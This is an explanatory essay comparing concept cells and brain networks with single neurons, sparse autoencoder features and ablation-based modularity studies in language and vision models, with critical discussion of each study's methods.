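Researchers studied single neurons in artificial networks before transformers existed. Barez and colleagues describe work from 2015 and 2016 on recurrent networks, which read text one step at a time. Researchers inspected neurons by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues reported the "sentiment neuron", a unit in a recurrent network that tracked whether a product review was positive or negative.

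In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues examined CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, and found the closest parallel to concept cells. One of its units responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and an image of the word "spider". The researchers called such units multimodal neurons and compared them with the concept cells that Quian Quiroga and colleagues had found in patients.

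The version of CLIP in the study was a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters, so the finding doesn't directly concern transformers. The unit also received the word as a picture, so the test is comparable to showing a patient a written name but not to saying the name aloud. And because CLIP learns from pictures paired with captions, its training directly rewards linking a thing's appearance to the words for it. The parallel is still striking, because an artificial unit can respond to both a thing's appearance and its name.

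### Most neurons are polysemantic

These neurons turned out to be exceptions. Barez and colleagues report that studies have repeatedly found widespread polysemanticity, and Dravid and colleagues note that most neurons in today's large models are hard to interpret. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, give some examples from an image classifier. One of its neurons responded to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. (Clock faces and combination locks are at least both round dials with numbers on them.)

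A single percentage for the share of polysemantic neurons would be misleading, because the result depends on the sample and on how broad a concept may be. Barez and colleagues also set a stricter standard than most studies, counting a neuron as polysemantic only if changing its activation affects the model's behaviour for both concepts. A neuron that reacts to boars but doesn't affect how the network handles them wouldn't qualify, and a list of the examples that activate it most strongly can't show whether it has that effect.

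### Sparse autoencoders

If a feature is a pattern across many neurons, researchers may do better to look for those patterns directly. The most common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that learns from the activity of a trained model. It uses sparse coding, as Olshausen and Field did with photographs.

Researchers begin by collecting the model's activity at one point, such as the output of an MLP block, for a large amount of text. Each token gives a vector h. The autoencoder first encodes h as a much longer list of numbers, z, in which no number is negative:

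z = ReLU(W₁h + b)

Solinsky and Pakhomov used lists 32 times as long as h. The autoencoder then tries to reconstruct h by multiplying each number in z by a fixed direction and adding the results:

h′ = W₂z

Training adjusts the weights to make the following total as small as possible:

(squared distance between h and h′) + λ × (sum of the numbers in z)

The second term penalises activity, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Without it, a network this wide could copy each number in h into its own place in z, which would reveal nothing. The penalty usually leaves only a few dozen of the thousands of numbers in z above zero for any token. Each position in z is a feature, and researchers interpret it as they would a neuron, by looking at the passages that activate it most.

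In the toy network with three features in two neurons, the neurons have activations of −0.5 and 0.87 when only feature B is present, and neither alone identifies B. From these activations, a well-trained autoencoder with three positions computes −0.5, 1 and −0.5. ReLU turns these into 0, 1 and 0, so only the position for B is active.

Solinsky and Pakhomov describe a much larger example, in which a team at Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder with 34 million features on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature was often active in passages about the Golden Gate Bridge, and another in passages about brain science.

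The Golden Gate Bridge feature is a direction across many of the model's activations, whereas a concept cell that responds to a landmark is a single neuron. The model has no single unit for the feature, and a second network, called an autoencoder, computes its strength. Another autoencoder with a different width or penalty may divide the same activity into different features. The equivalent in the brain would be a pattern across many cells, which a researcher could detect only by recording those cells together. The feature therefore shows that information about the bridge is easy to separate from the rest, but not that the model has dedicated a neuron to it.

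Sparse autoencoders also have several known faults. One is shrinkage, which means that they systematically understate how active their features are. Suppose a feature has a true strength of 1 and λ is 0.2. If the autoencoder assigns it a value of 1, the reconstruction is perfect and the penalty is 0.2. If it assigns 0.9, the squared error is 0.01 and the penalty is 0.18, for a lower total of 0.19. Researchers can avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the largest values in z.

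Another fault is absorption, in which a specific feature partly replaces a general one. A passage about a robin could activate a "bird" feature and a "robin" feature, each with a strength of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. If the robin feature's direction already includes the bird direction, the robin feature can represent both with a strength of about 1.4, for a penalty of about 1.4λ. The bird feature then does not activate for robins, and someone looking only at its top examples would not notice the gap.

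There is also no objective test of whether the features are the right units. Solinsky and Pakhomov call this a matter of subjective human judgement. Barez and colleagues warn that many extracted features may be illusory or have no effect on the model, and that the method can produce interpretable features even where there is no superposition. Finding many interpretable features therefore doesn't prove that the model's neurons share them in the way the theory describes.

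### Matching neurons across models

Another way to find neurons worth studying is to look for ones that recur in separately trained models. A neuron that appears in several models probably reflects something in the data rather than an accident of one model's training. *Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid, 2023) introduced the approach for vision models, including the convolutional version of CLIP. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting weights. Only 1% to 5% of the neurons had counterparts in the other copies, and most of these had clear interpretations.

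In June 2026, Dravid and colleagues extended the method to models of very different sizes, from families with different designs and training data. To compare two language models, they ran about 10 million tokens of the same text through both. The models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers compared activations over the shortest stretches of text whose boundaries both models shared. For every pair of neurons, one from each model, they calculated how closely their activations rose and fell together.

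Two neurons in different models match if each correlates more strongly with the other than with any other neuron in the other's model. If neuron 7 in model A correlates most strongly with neuron 12 in model B, at 0.6, but neuron 12 correlates at 0.8 with neuron 30 in model A, then neurons 7 and 12 don't match. There is no minimum correlation, so a match can be weak, but very few matches arise by chance. When the researchers shuffled the text positions for one of the models, only 20 to 100 matches remained.

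The number of matched neurons, R, grew with the average number of neurons per model, N, according to a power law:

R = c × N^α

Here c is a constant, and the exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. Since α is below 1, larger models have more matched neurons, but these make up a smaller share of the total. A model with ten times as many neurons would have about 3.2 (10^0.5) to 5 (10^0.7) times as many matched ones.

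| | Small model | Ten times larger, α = 0.5 | Ten times larger, α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Matched neurons | 5,000 | 15,800 | 25,100 |
| Share matched | 5% | 1.6% | 2.5% |

The language models ranged from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons. Vision models gave exponents in the same range as the language models, and untrained networks showed no such trend. The power laws fit almost perfectly (R² around 0.99), but each curve has only three to six points, and many formulas would fit a smooth increase over so few points. The vision model DINOv3, however, showed no clear trend. Its training adds constraints on the activity of its middle layers, and Dravid and colleagues suspect these constraints change how features are organised.

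The matching rule could also explain part of the shrinking share. In a larger model, more neurons could turn out to be the closest counterpart, so a weak but genuine match is more likely to be missed. Dravid and colleagues tried a looser rule that accepted any pair in which each neuron was among the other's top few counterparts. The exponents barely changed, which makes this explanation less likely, although the top few are also a smaller fraction of the neurons in a larger model.

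### Matched neurons become more selective

Dravid and colleagues also measured how concentrated each neuron's effect on the next token was in language models. They compared the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream with the vector for every token in the vocabulary, and calculated how far a few tokens stood out from the rest. This concentration rose with model size for matched neurons and stayed near zero for the others. It measures what a neuron promotes rather than what it responds to, so it isn't comparable with the lifetime sparseness of human cells.

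In vision models, the researchers had GPT-5.4 judge whether each neuron's top 20 images shared a single visual feature. The share that passed rose with model size for matched neurons and fell for the others. As language models increased in size, their matched neurons were also more likely to have their top examples in code and mathematics. Models in the same family had trained on the same mix of text, so the larger ones hadn't just seen more code. As a single illustration, the JavaScript neuron that scored 0.98 was matched and the one that scored 0.09 was not.

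### The capacity model

Dravid and colleagues explain both trends with a model of how a network distributes limited capacity. The model ranks features r = 1, 2, 3 and so on by how useful they are for the network's predictions. A feature's importance falls with rank as 1/r^β, where β is greater than 1. Each feature also has an isolation score, s, based on the neuron that represents it most cleanly. The score is the variation in that neuron's activity due to the feature, divided by the variation due to everything else. A large s means the neuron is nearly monosemantic.

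The network chooses the scores so as to maximise

the sum of (importance × log(1 + s)) over all features

while the scores together can't exceed a budget proportional to N. The logarithm means that making a messy feature cleaner helps a lot, while perfecting a clean one helps little. The best solution is

s = (r₀/r)^β − 1

for features ranked above a cutoff r₀, and zero for the rest, which remain mixed together. In large networks, the cutoff grows in proportion to N^(1/β). With β = 2, a network with a cutoff of 100 would have a cutoff of about 314 after growing tenfold.

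| Rank of feature | s in the small network | s in the network ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99 | 985 |
| 50 | 3 | 38 |
| 100 | 0 | 8.9 |
| 200 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 500 | 0 | 0 |

Isolated features should be easier to match, because the remaining neurons mix features differently in each network. If two networks isolate a feature equally well, the model predicts a correlation of s/(1 + s) between their neurons for that feature, or 0.75 for an s of 3 and 0.99 for an s of 99. If a match requires an s of at least 2, the small network in the table has 57 features that qualify and the large one has 181. The large network has roughly three times as many of these features with ten times as many neurons, and its top features are much cleaner.

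The model is plausible, but its fit to the exponents isn't strong evidence for it. An α of 0.5 implies a β of 2 and an α of 0.7 implies a β of about 1.4, but nobody has measured β separately to check. The growing contrast between matched and unmatched neurons is a better test, because it follows for any β above 1. The model also assumes that there are more features than neurons, so it can't be independent evidence for superposition.

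The model predicts that the most useful features get the most selective neurons, which would fit the finding that concept cells in patients respond most often to relatives and other familiar people. But patients have different relatives, so many of one patient's most selective cells would have no match in another's brain. Language models were trained on much of the same internet text, which may be why their most selective neurons are the ones they share.

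### Grandmother cells in tables

In *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, Knauer and Rodner (2026) looked for neurons that respond to a single concept. They studied TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables instead of text. The tables described emergency department visits, and the model predicted outcomes such as death or admission to intensive care. Knauer and Rodner used the patients' diagnosis codes as the candidate concepts.

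For each neuron and diagnosis, Knauer and Rodner calculated a surprise score, which is high if few other neurons carry as much information about that diagnosis. A neuron's selectivity for a diagnosis is its score for that diagnosis divided by the sum of its scores for all diagnoses. A true grandmother cell would have a selectivity close to 1. Most neurons were neither informative nor selective, and the highest selectivity was 0.73, for a neuron associated with congenital malformations. The best candidate was statistically significant in only two of the four prediction tasks. Knauer and Rodner conclude that they found no grandmother cells.

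This measure of selectivity depends heavily on how many concepts the researchers include. A neuron with scores of 6, 1 and 1 for three diagnoses has a selectivity of 0.75 for the first. If they add six more diagnoses with a score of 1 each, its selectivity drops to 0.43, although the neuron hasn't changed. As in the BERT experiment, the "neurons" were coordinates of each layer's output, so the search didn't cover the MLP neurons, where dedicated units are more likely in theory.

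In *ConceptTracer*, Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) repeated the search on a newer version of TabPFN, using a different measure of information and only diagnoses with at least 100 cases. Fewer than 1% of neurons were significantly informative and selective. The leading candidates in the first search involved congenital malformations and transport accidents, but neither concept was among the leading ones in the second. Either the two versions of TabPFN organise diagnoses differently, or the method is too unstable to identify individual specialised neurons.

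### Part-of-speech neurons and what decoding proves

*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* starts from the finding that different neurons in the brain process different grammatical categories, and concludes that language models "operate in a similar way". Its evidence comes from tests in which Llama 3 continued unfinished sentences whose next word was clearly a noun, verb, adjective or adverb.

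For each sentence, the researchers estimated how much every MLP neuron contributed to the prediction and kept the top 5% in each layer. (They used one of the two weighted sums in each gated neuron rather than its final activation.) They then selected the neurons that appeared in this top group more often for some categories than for others, and trained a classifier to identify the next word's category from which of these neurons were in the top group. In the last layer, 97 neurons were enough for 91% accuracy, compared with about 42% for always guessing "noun".

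This is less direct than reading the category from the neurons' activity. The classifier's input was each neuron's estimated contribution to the model's prediction, and that estimate already depends on what the model was about to predict. The classifier may therefore have detected the prediction itself. The accuracy also doesn't show that these neurons are special, because 97 random neurons might have done nearly as well, as random samples of cells did in Jamali and colleagues' experiment.

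The experiment includes no brain recordings, so the analogy depends on a general resemblance. In Llama 3, some neurons were important for one category and others for several, and the researchers compare this with the mix of specialisation and overlap in the brain. That description would fit almost any network between one where each neuron serves a single category and one where every neuron serves all categories equally. A closer comparison would involve checking whether the proportions of specialised and shared neurons are similar, or whether the same categories share neurons in both systems.

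A neuron need not specialise in a property even when researchers can decode that property from its activity. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, tested each neuron in several Pythia models as a detector for everyday concepts such as "dog". For each concept, they used 400 sentences about it and 1,000 about other things, and called a neuron an expert if it separated the two sets well enough.

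A neuron that responds equally to every animal would still qualify as an excellent dog expert. If 40 of 1,000 concepts are animals, about 39 of the 1,000 sentences that aren't about dogs will be about other animals. The neuron will respond to those 39 and to all 400 dog sentences, so 91% of the sentences it responds to will be about dogs.

The experts in Pythia did overlap in this way. Of the neurons that were experts for all four of "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah", 42% were also experts for "animal". The more similar people judged two concepts to be, the more experts they tended to share. In the largest model, the correlation was 0.79, close to the 0.84 between different people's judgements. This is good evidence that the model organises concepts somewhat as people do, but it comes from neurons that respond to many related things. To show that a neuron specialises in dogs, researchers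 would have to test it against cats and wolves rather than a random mix of topics.

A model may also not use information that researchers can decode from it. Solinsky and Pakhomov studied how the small model Pythia-70m chooses between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "the men in the park". Removing certain sparse-autoencoder features from the word "men" made the model produce singular verbs. Other features also marked plural nouns, and a probe could use them to detect a plural, but they had no effect on the verb.

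## Experiments that damage, silence or stimulate neurons

To find out what a neuron is needed for, researchers have to remove it or change its activity and see what goes wrong. A neuron can respond strongly to something without being needed by the brain or network, like the features in Pythia-70m that marked plural nouns but had no effect on the verb. A neuron may also have spare copies. In Lettvin's story, removing one of the 18,000 mother cells would have changed nothing, although each was perfectly selective. But a neuron that is equally active for every word may be indispensable.

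### What damage can show

Suppose damage to a group of neurons, A, lowers a patient's score on a grammar test but not on an arithmetic test. Group A may be specialised for grammar, or the grammar test may just be harder, so that almost any damage would lower that score first. Damage to another group, B, can show which explanation is right. The scores below are invented.

| Damage | Grammar | Arithmetic |
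|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| Group A | 50% | 88% |
| Group B | 89% | 45% |

Difficulty alone can't explain both results, since grammar would have to be harder than arithmetic in one case and easier in the other. This pattern, which neuroscientists call a double dissociation, shows that the two groups do different work. Two tests aren't enough to show that every neuron in group A matters for grammar, or that group A does nothing else.

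### Strokes, surgery and patient H.M.

Researchers can't damage a person's brain to test a theory, so they study patients whose brains were damaged by illness, injury or surgery. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2024) summarises research on aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. People with damage confined to language areas have serious trouble with language but can largely still do arithmetic, reason, and work out what other people believe.

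Henry Molaison, long known as H.M., is the most important patient for the study of concept cells. In 1953, a surgeon removed much of the medial temporal lobe on both sides of his brain to treat his epilepsy. According to *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M*, later scans showed that the operation had removed most of the amygdala, roughly the front two centimetres of the hippocampus and some of the surrounding cortex. H.M. could no longer form new memories of events. His intelligence was unaffected, and *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* reports that his IQ was 116 at age 44.

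H.M. also kept much of the general knowledge he had before the operation. Arruda and Quian Quiroga report that he performed about as well as healthy people on tests of such knowledge. He knew that he had once had a birthday party, but not where it took place or who came. By contrast, people with semantic dementia, a disease that destroys tissue near the front of the temporal lobe, gradually lose their knowledge of what things are, while their memory for events is relatively well preserved. The two conditions form a double dissociation between general knowledge and memory for events.

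This suggests that concept cells don't hold the only copy of what a person knows about Jennifer Aniston. If they did, removing most of the region should erase that knowledge. Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe the cells as pointers that link the people and places in a memory to details stored elsewhere in the cortex.

Roughly the back half of H.M.'s hippocampus survived the surgery, and nobody established whether it still worked, which weakens the argument. The cells for any one concept seem to be scattered among cells for other things. Waydo and colleagues estimated that about five million cells respond to a typical object, so losing half of them would leave millions. Partial damage might therefore weaken every concept a little instead of erasing any of them. Such scattering would also prevent a surgeon from cutting out only the cells for one person, as Akakhievitch did to Portnoy.

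H.M. had great difficulty acquiring new general knowledge. *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* describes an attempt to teach him eight rare words, such as "quotidian" and "manumit". Healthy volunteers learned them in 7.3 trials on average. H.M. had learned none after 20 trials, and the researchers estimated that he would have needed 335. The medial temporal lobe therefore seems important for learning what a word means, even if the knowledge later survives without most of that region.

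*Remote Memory in Epilepsy* reports that people with temporal lobe epilepsy are worse than healthy people at naming famous faces and answering questions about news events, sometimes even before surgery. Rice, Caswell and colleagues (2018), in *The Roles of Left Versus Right Anterior Temporal Lobes in Semantic Memory*, tested 40 patients after surgery on the front of one temporal lobe and found that they had trouble naming and recognising famous faces. These deficits could mean that old knowledge still depends partly on the hippocampus. But the surgery also removes cortex of the kind that semantic dementia destroys, so the deficits after surgery can't show which tissue is responsible.

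### Stimulating face-selective cortex

Doctors can also disturb a small area of the brain for a few seconds by passing a current through electrodes that are already in place. Parvizi, Jacques and colleagues did this in one patient's fusiform gyrus, a fold on the underside of the brain where some areas respond more to faces than to other things (*Electrical stimulation of human fusiform face-selective regions distorts face perception*, 2012). Faces looked distorted to the patient, but other objects did not. Nothing happened when the researchers only pretended to stimulate, or when they used a nearby pair of electrodes that wasn't selective for faces. The patient could still name famous people from photographs, so the current changed how faces looked without noticeably impairing his ability to recognise them.

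A larger experiment found a weaker link between how selectively a patch of cortex responds and whether it is needed. Schrouff, Raccah and colleagues (2020), in *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing*, stimulated 52 sites in the fusiform gyrus, each the patch of cortex under an electrode about two millimetres wide.

| Type of site | Stimulated | Distorted faces | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
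| Selective for human faces | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| Not selective | 28 | 3 | 11% |

Stimulating three quarters of the selective sites had no effect. If selectivity made no difference, six or more of the nine effective sites would still be selective by chance about 16% of the time. Location predicted the effects better than selectivity did. All nine effective sites were among the 31 stimulated in the back part of the fusiform gyrus, and none of the 21 sites further forward had any effect. In one patient, stimulating one selective site made a face seem to wiggle or turn into a cartoon, while stimulating two others a centimetre away did nothing.

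Schrouff and colleagues think stimulating the three exceptions had an effect because the current spread to adjacent selective cortex. If so, every effect involved face-selective tissue, although stimulating most face-selective sites still produced no reported change. The patients' reports are also a crude measure, because patients only said whether a face they were looking at had changed. Stimulation could affect recognition without visibly distorting the face. *Intracerebral Electrophysiological Recordings to Understand the Neural Basis of Human Face Recognition* describes a patient who couldn't tell unfamiliar faces apart during stimulation of a face-selective site.

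A current can also affect areas beyond the place where it enters the brain. *Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity* reports that in one patient, stimulating any of four face-selective areas made distant areas less selective, including some on the other side of the brain. The tissue directly under an electrode also contains many thousands of cells. Nobody can silence one chosen concept cell in a person, so there is no direct evidence about whether people need any particular concept cell for anything.

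### Stimulating a few chosen cells in rodents

Experiments on rodents can be far more precise. *A network model of the barrel cortex combined with a differentiator detector* cites experiments in which stimulating a single cell in the motor cortex made a whisker move. Stimulating a single cell in the barrel cortex, which processes touch from the whiskers, had a weak but statistically significant effect on behaviour.

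Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues (2020), in *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, measured how many cells must be activated for a mouse to notice. They made cells in the barrel cortex produce a protein that activates them when light hits it, then aimed a laser at chosen cells. The mice got sugar water if they licked a spout after the stimulation. With 200 cells targeted, they licked on 88% of trials, compared with 11% without stimulation. The researchers then reduced the number of targets to as few as five and counted how many cells became active. The mice began to notice at about 14 active cells, and their performance levelled off at about 37.

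Dalgleish and colleagues chose these cells because they produced enough of the protein, whatever they normally responded to, and trained the mice to detect their activation. The result is therefore not evidence that the cells were specialised. The experiment shows that the rest of the brain can learn to use a signal from very few cells, as a sparse code requires, but not that it normally relies on so few or that losing those 14 cells would impair a mouse.

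Stimulating one cell also affects others. Dalgleish and colleagues cite work, mostly on anaesthetised animals, in which strongly stimulating one cell activated about 2% of nearby excitatory cells and 30% of nearby inhibitory ones. In their own experiment, activity in the surrounding cells fell as the number of stimulated cells rose. Knauer and Stüttgen (2019), in *Assessing the Impact of Single-Cell Stimulation on Local Networks*, conclude that one cortical cell can measurably influence movement, perception and the state of the whole brain, but that how it does so is unresolved.

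A closer test of specialisation would select cells by what they respond to. *Advantages, Pitfalls, and Developments of All Optical Interrogation Strategies of Microcircuits* explains that this takes a laser that can reach individual cells, because cells with different preferences are mixed together in the rodent visual cortex. *The emergence of molecular systems neuroscience* describes an experiment on the visual cortex in which manipulating as few as two identified cells changed the network's activity and the animal's behaviour. The same technique could in principle answer the question about concept cells, but only in animals, which can't take the tests with written names.

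### Borrowing a test from brain imaging

Researchers can remove any set of units from a language model and put it back afterwards. AlKhamissi and colleagues chose which units to remove with a localiser, a short brain-scanner test that neuroscientists use to find a person's language areas. They gave 18 models 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, then picked out the units whose activity was most consistently higher for the sentences. In further tests, these units, like human language areas, responded most to sentences, less to scrambled sentences and least to strings of made-up words. The units also responded less to arithmetic and computer code than to ordinary language.

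They then removed the units in ten of the models. Removing the top 0.125% substantially lowered scores on three language benchmarks, while removing the same number of random units had very little effect. With the top 1% removed, models could no longer complete "The quick brown fox". One wrote "fool" repeatedly, though it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" when random units were removed instead.

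The units were coordinates of the residual stream after each layer, not MLP neurons. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 131,072 of them, so 1% is about 1,300. Changing one coordinate alters the input to all later layers, which may be why removing so few units did so much damage. The random units weren't matched to the language units for typical activity, so some of the difference may have arisen because the language units had larger values, not because they were more specialised.

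The results for other abilities were mixed. The researchers looked for units for demanding reasoning by comparing hard arithmetic problems with easy ones, and for units for social reasoning by comparing stories about people with false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. Removing the selected units had the predicted effect in only three of ten models for reasoning and four of ten for social tasks. The study used only one benchmark for each ability and no model with more than 13 billion parameters, so the failures don't rule out specialisation in larger models.

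The models also didn't show the separation between language and reasoning seen in aphasia. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that a model without its language units can't process the question, so it fails every task, including arithmetic. A person with aphasia can look at a written sum or a picture, but these models receive everything as text. To find out whether reasoning and language use different neurons, researchers need a test that doesn't impair the model's ability to read the question.

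### Forty-six tasks in six models

Han, Andreas, Fedorenko and de Varda designed such a test in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They used 46 tasks in four domains, and neuroscientists associate each domain with a different brain network. Eight tasks tested language, mainly grammar. Twenty tested formal reasoning, including arithmetic, logic and code. Nine tested physical reasoning, such as whether an object floats, and nine tested social reasoning, such as how someone feels after losing a competition. They ran the tasks on six models with between 24 and 123 billion parameters.

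Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers. In one pair, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are" and "The key on the table" with "is". The model reads the same kind of sentence in both, so comparing them largely cancels out the neurons used for reading in general and isolates the ones that determine the answer.

Testing more than a million neurons one at a time would take too long, so the researchers estimated each neuron's importance with a method called attribution patching:

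score = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient measures how much the model's preference for the right answer would change if the neuron's activation rose slightly. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and its gradient is 0.1. Its score is the difference in activation times the gradient, or 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15. If another neuron has a difference of 3 but nothing later in the model uses its signal, its gradient is zero and so is its score. A probe would rate the second neuron at least as highly as the first, so the gradient corrects the main weakness of probes. The score is an approximation because it assumes that the effect of a change in activation is proportional to the size of the change.

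For each task, the researchers kept the top 0.1% of neurons, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks by dividing the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

These percentages mean little unless we know how much overlap chance would produce. If each task's set were a random 0.1% of the neurons, about 0.1% of one set would also be in the other. Two sets of 1,311 would then share 1.3 neurons on average, or 0.05% of the roughly 2,621 neurons in either set.

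| Pair of tasks | Overlap | Shared neurons, for sets of 1,311 |
|---|---|---|
| Same domain | 12.9% | about 300 |
| Different domains | 3.0% | about 76 |
| Random sets | 0.05% | about 1.3 |

Tasks in different domains share few neurons, but still about 60 times as many as chance would predict. Some of this excess probably arises because most of the important neurons were in the middle and later layers. If the important neurons for every task were in the same tenth of the model, random sets from that tenth would overlap by about 0.5%. That is still well below the observed 3.0%, so the domains seem to have some neurons in common.

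The researchers then tested whether the selected neurons mattered by changing their activity. While the model worked on one task, they set the neurons that were important for a different task to the values those neurons would have had on the alternative version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5 when they weren't.

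| Domain of the changed neurons | Drop on other tasks in that domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

This pattern is a double dissociation, and it appears in several domains. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference wasn't statistically significant. In one example, the researchers asked a model how heat affects a rubber band. Without its language neurons, the model got the physics right but made grammatical mistakes. It wrote good English but reached the wrong conclusions when it lacked its physical reasoning neurons instead.

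The size of the drops depends heavily on the method. Giving a neuron its value from the alternative problem removes information and also supplies evidence for the wrong answer. When the researchers used each neuron's average activation instead, in one 32-billion-parameter model, the drop within a domain was only 6.2 points for language, 8.0 for formal reasoning and just under 2 for the other two. The drops across domains were smaller still, at about 0.6 points, so the specialisation remains. But the model could do most of the tasks without these neurons.

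The result also depends on how many neurons count as important. With the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. The most influential neurons for a task are therefore fairly specialised, while the thousands that contribute a little are mostly general. If the modules had sharp boundaries, the difference between the two overlaps would not shrink like this as the threshold changed.

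### Is the pattern in the model or in the tasks?

Tasks in the same domain use similar words, which could make them share neurons even if the reasoning had nothing in common. To check this, Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2, a much smaller model with 124 million parameters. GPT-2 got both versions of a problem right 77% of the time on the language tasks, but only 3% to 9% of the time on the three kinds of reasoning. Guessing would give 25%, but GPT-2 tended to prefer the same answer to both versions, so it could get only one right. Its neurons separated language from everything else but didn't clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning.

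This makes it unlikely that shared vocabulary alone produces the pattern, since GPT-2 was given the same words. It is weaker evidence that modularity comes with the ability to reason, because attribution patching will find little in a model that barely distinguishes two versions of a problem, however the model is organised. GPT-2 also differs from the other models in size and training. A better comparison would follow one model through training and check whether the groups separate as its reasoning improves.

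The researchers also grouped the tasks by how similar their wording was. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the four domains and 0 is no better than chance, the groups based on shared neurons scored 0.78 and the best groups based on wording scored 0.39. Wording therefore explains only part of the pattern.

The evidence that this organisation mirrors the brain's is weaker, because the experiment involved no brain recordings. Han and colleagues assigned the tasks to domains using earlier research on what each brain network does, and they acknowledge that many of the tasks have not been tested on people in a scanner. If some of the physical reasoning tasks activated the brain's network for formal reasoning, the models would still be modular but would match the brain less closely.

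### Circuits of a few hundred neurons

It is easier to show that a group of neurons influences a task than to show that the group is enough for it. Arora and colleagues tested both for the choice between singular and plural verbs in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They call a set of neurons faithful if the model still performs the task when every other MLP neuron is fixed at its average activation, and complete if the model fails when only the neurons in the set are fixed in this way.

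Suppose the intact model scores "are" 4 units higher than "is", and the gap disappears when all its MLP neurons are fixed. If a set of neurons on its own restores the gap to 3.8, its faithfulness is 3.8 / 4, or 0.95. If a gap of 0.2 remains when only that set is fixed, its completeness is 0.2 / 4, or 0.05. A perfect set would score 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness. A set of about 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons came close to both scores.

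Sparse autoencoders needed about as many features to do the same job. This is surprising because researchers had turned to autoencoders believing that circuits made of neurons would be far larger. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons should have used the neurons inside the MLP block instead of the coordinates of the block's output, where circuits are about 100 times larger. The difference in size fits the theory of privileged bases, because only the neurons have a nonlinearity of their own.

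The 200 neurons are only part of the mechanism, because the test left attention running, and the model needs attention to carry information about the subject to the position of the verb. Choosing between two verb forms is also a very narrow task, so a small circuit for it doesn't imply that the model handles every concept with a few hundred neurons.

Arora and colleagues also studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their method selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 whose descriptions made sense and sorted them into groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Another neuron responds when a state capital is about to appear in the text. In most of 50 such questions, changing the activation of this neuron alone made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

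This result seems to contradict Wu and colleagues, who couldn't make a model write about Paris by fixing the activation of one concept-selective neuron. But the capital neuron only has to shift the model from one candidate answer to another, whereas the Paris neuron had to introduce a new topic into an unrelated story. Wu and colleagues also picked their neuron for its selectivity, while Arora and colleagues picked theirs for its estimated effect on the answer.

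### Brain regions and scattered neurons

Brain networks are physically very different from the groups of neurons in models. The brain's language network consists of several areas, mostly on the left side, each with millions of neighbouring cells. A model's language neurons are a few thousand units scattered across its layers, among neurons for arithmetic and physics, and they are grouped together only because they scored above a threshold.

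Neuroscientists use thresholds too, when they use a localiser to pick out the parts of the brain that respond most strongly. But these parts tend to lie together and in similar places in different people, so a brain network's identity doesn't depend on the exact cutoff.

Because brains and models are laid out differently, local damage affects them differently. A stroke destroys neighbouring cells whatever their function, and it can cause aphasia because cells involved in language are close together. In a model, the order of MLP neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so removing a block of adjacent ones would amount to removing a random sample of that layer. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that removing random units did little harm. A model's neurons could therefore be as specialised as the brain's without local damage ever causing anything like aphasia.

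The experiments on models also concern groups that serve whole domains, such as grammar or physics. A concept cell for Jackie Chan is much more narrowly specialised. Models and brains could divide their work between similar groups even if nothing in a model resembled a concept cell.

### Does modularity come from saving energy?

One explanation for the brain's specialised networks is that they save energy. The brain accounts for roughly 20% of the body's energy use, and activating only the cells that a task needs takes less energy than activating all of them. Han and colleagues point out that nothing in a transformer's training penalises it for having many active neurons. If a transformer becomes modular anyway, modularity doesn't require an energy limit.

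This is a good argument against energy as a *necessary* cause, but energy may still have played a part in the brain. Two systems can reach the same arrangement for different reasons, and energy could have made the brain's networks more separate than they would otherwise be. It could also help explain why cells with the same job lie together, a feature that the models lack.

Han and colleagues suggest that both systems became modular to avoid interference. Someone reading the end of a detective novel may need to follow the grammar, work out the suspects' motives and judge whether a bullet could have come through the window, all at once. If the same neurons did all three, their signals would get mixed up. Learning would suffer too, because adjusting a neuron to improve reasoning about physics could make the processing of grammar worse. This fits the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, in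 which features that often occurred together were more likely to get their own neurons.

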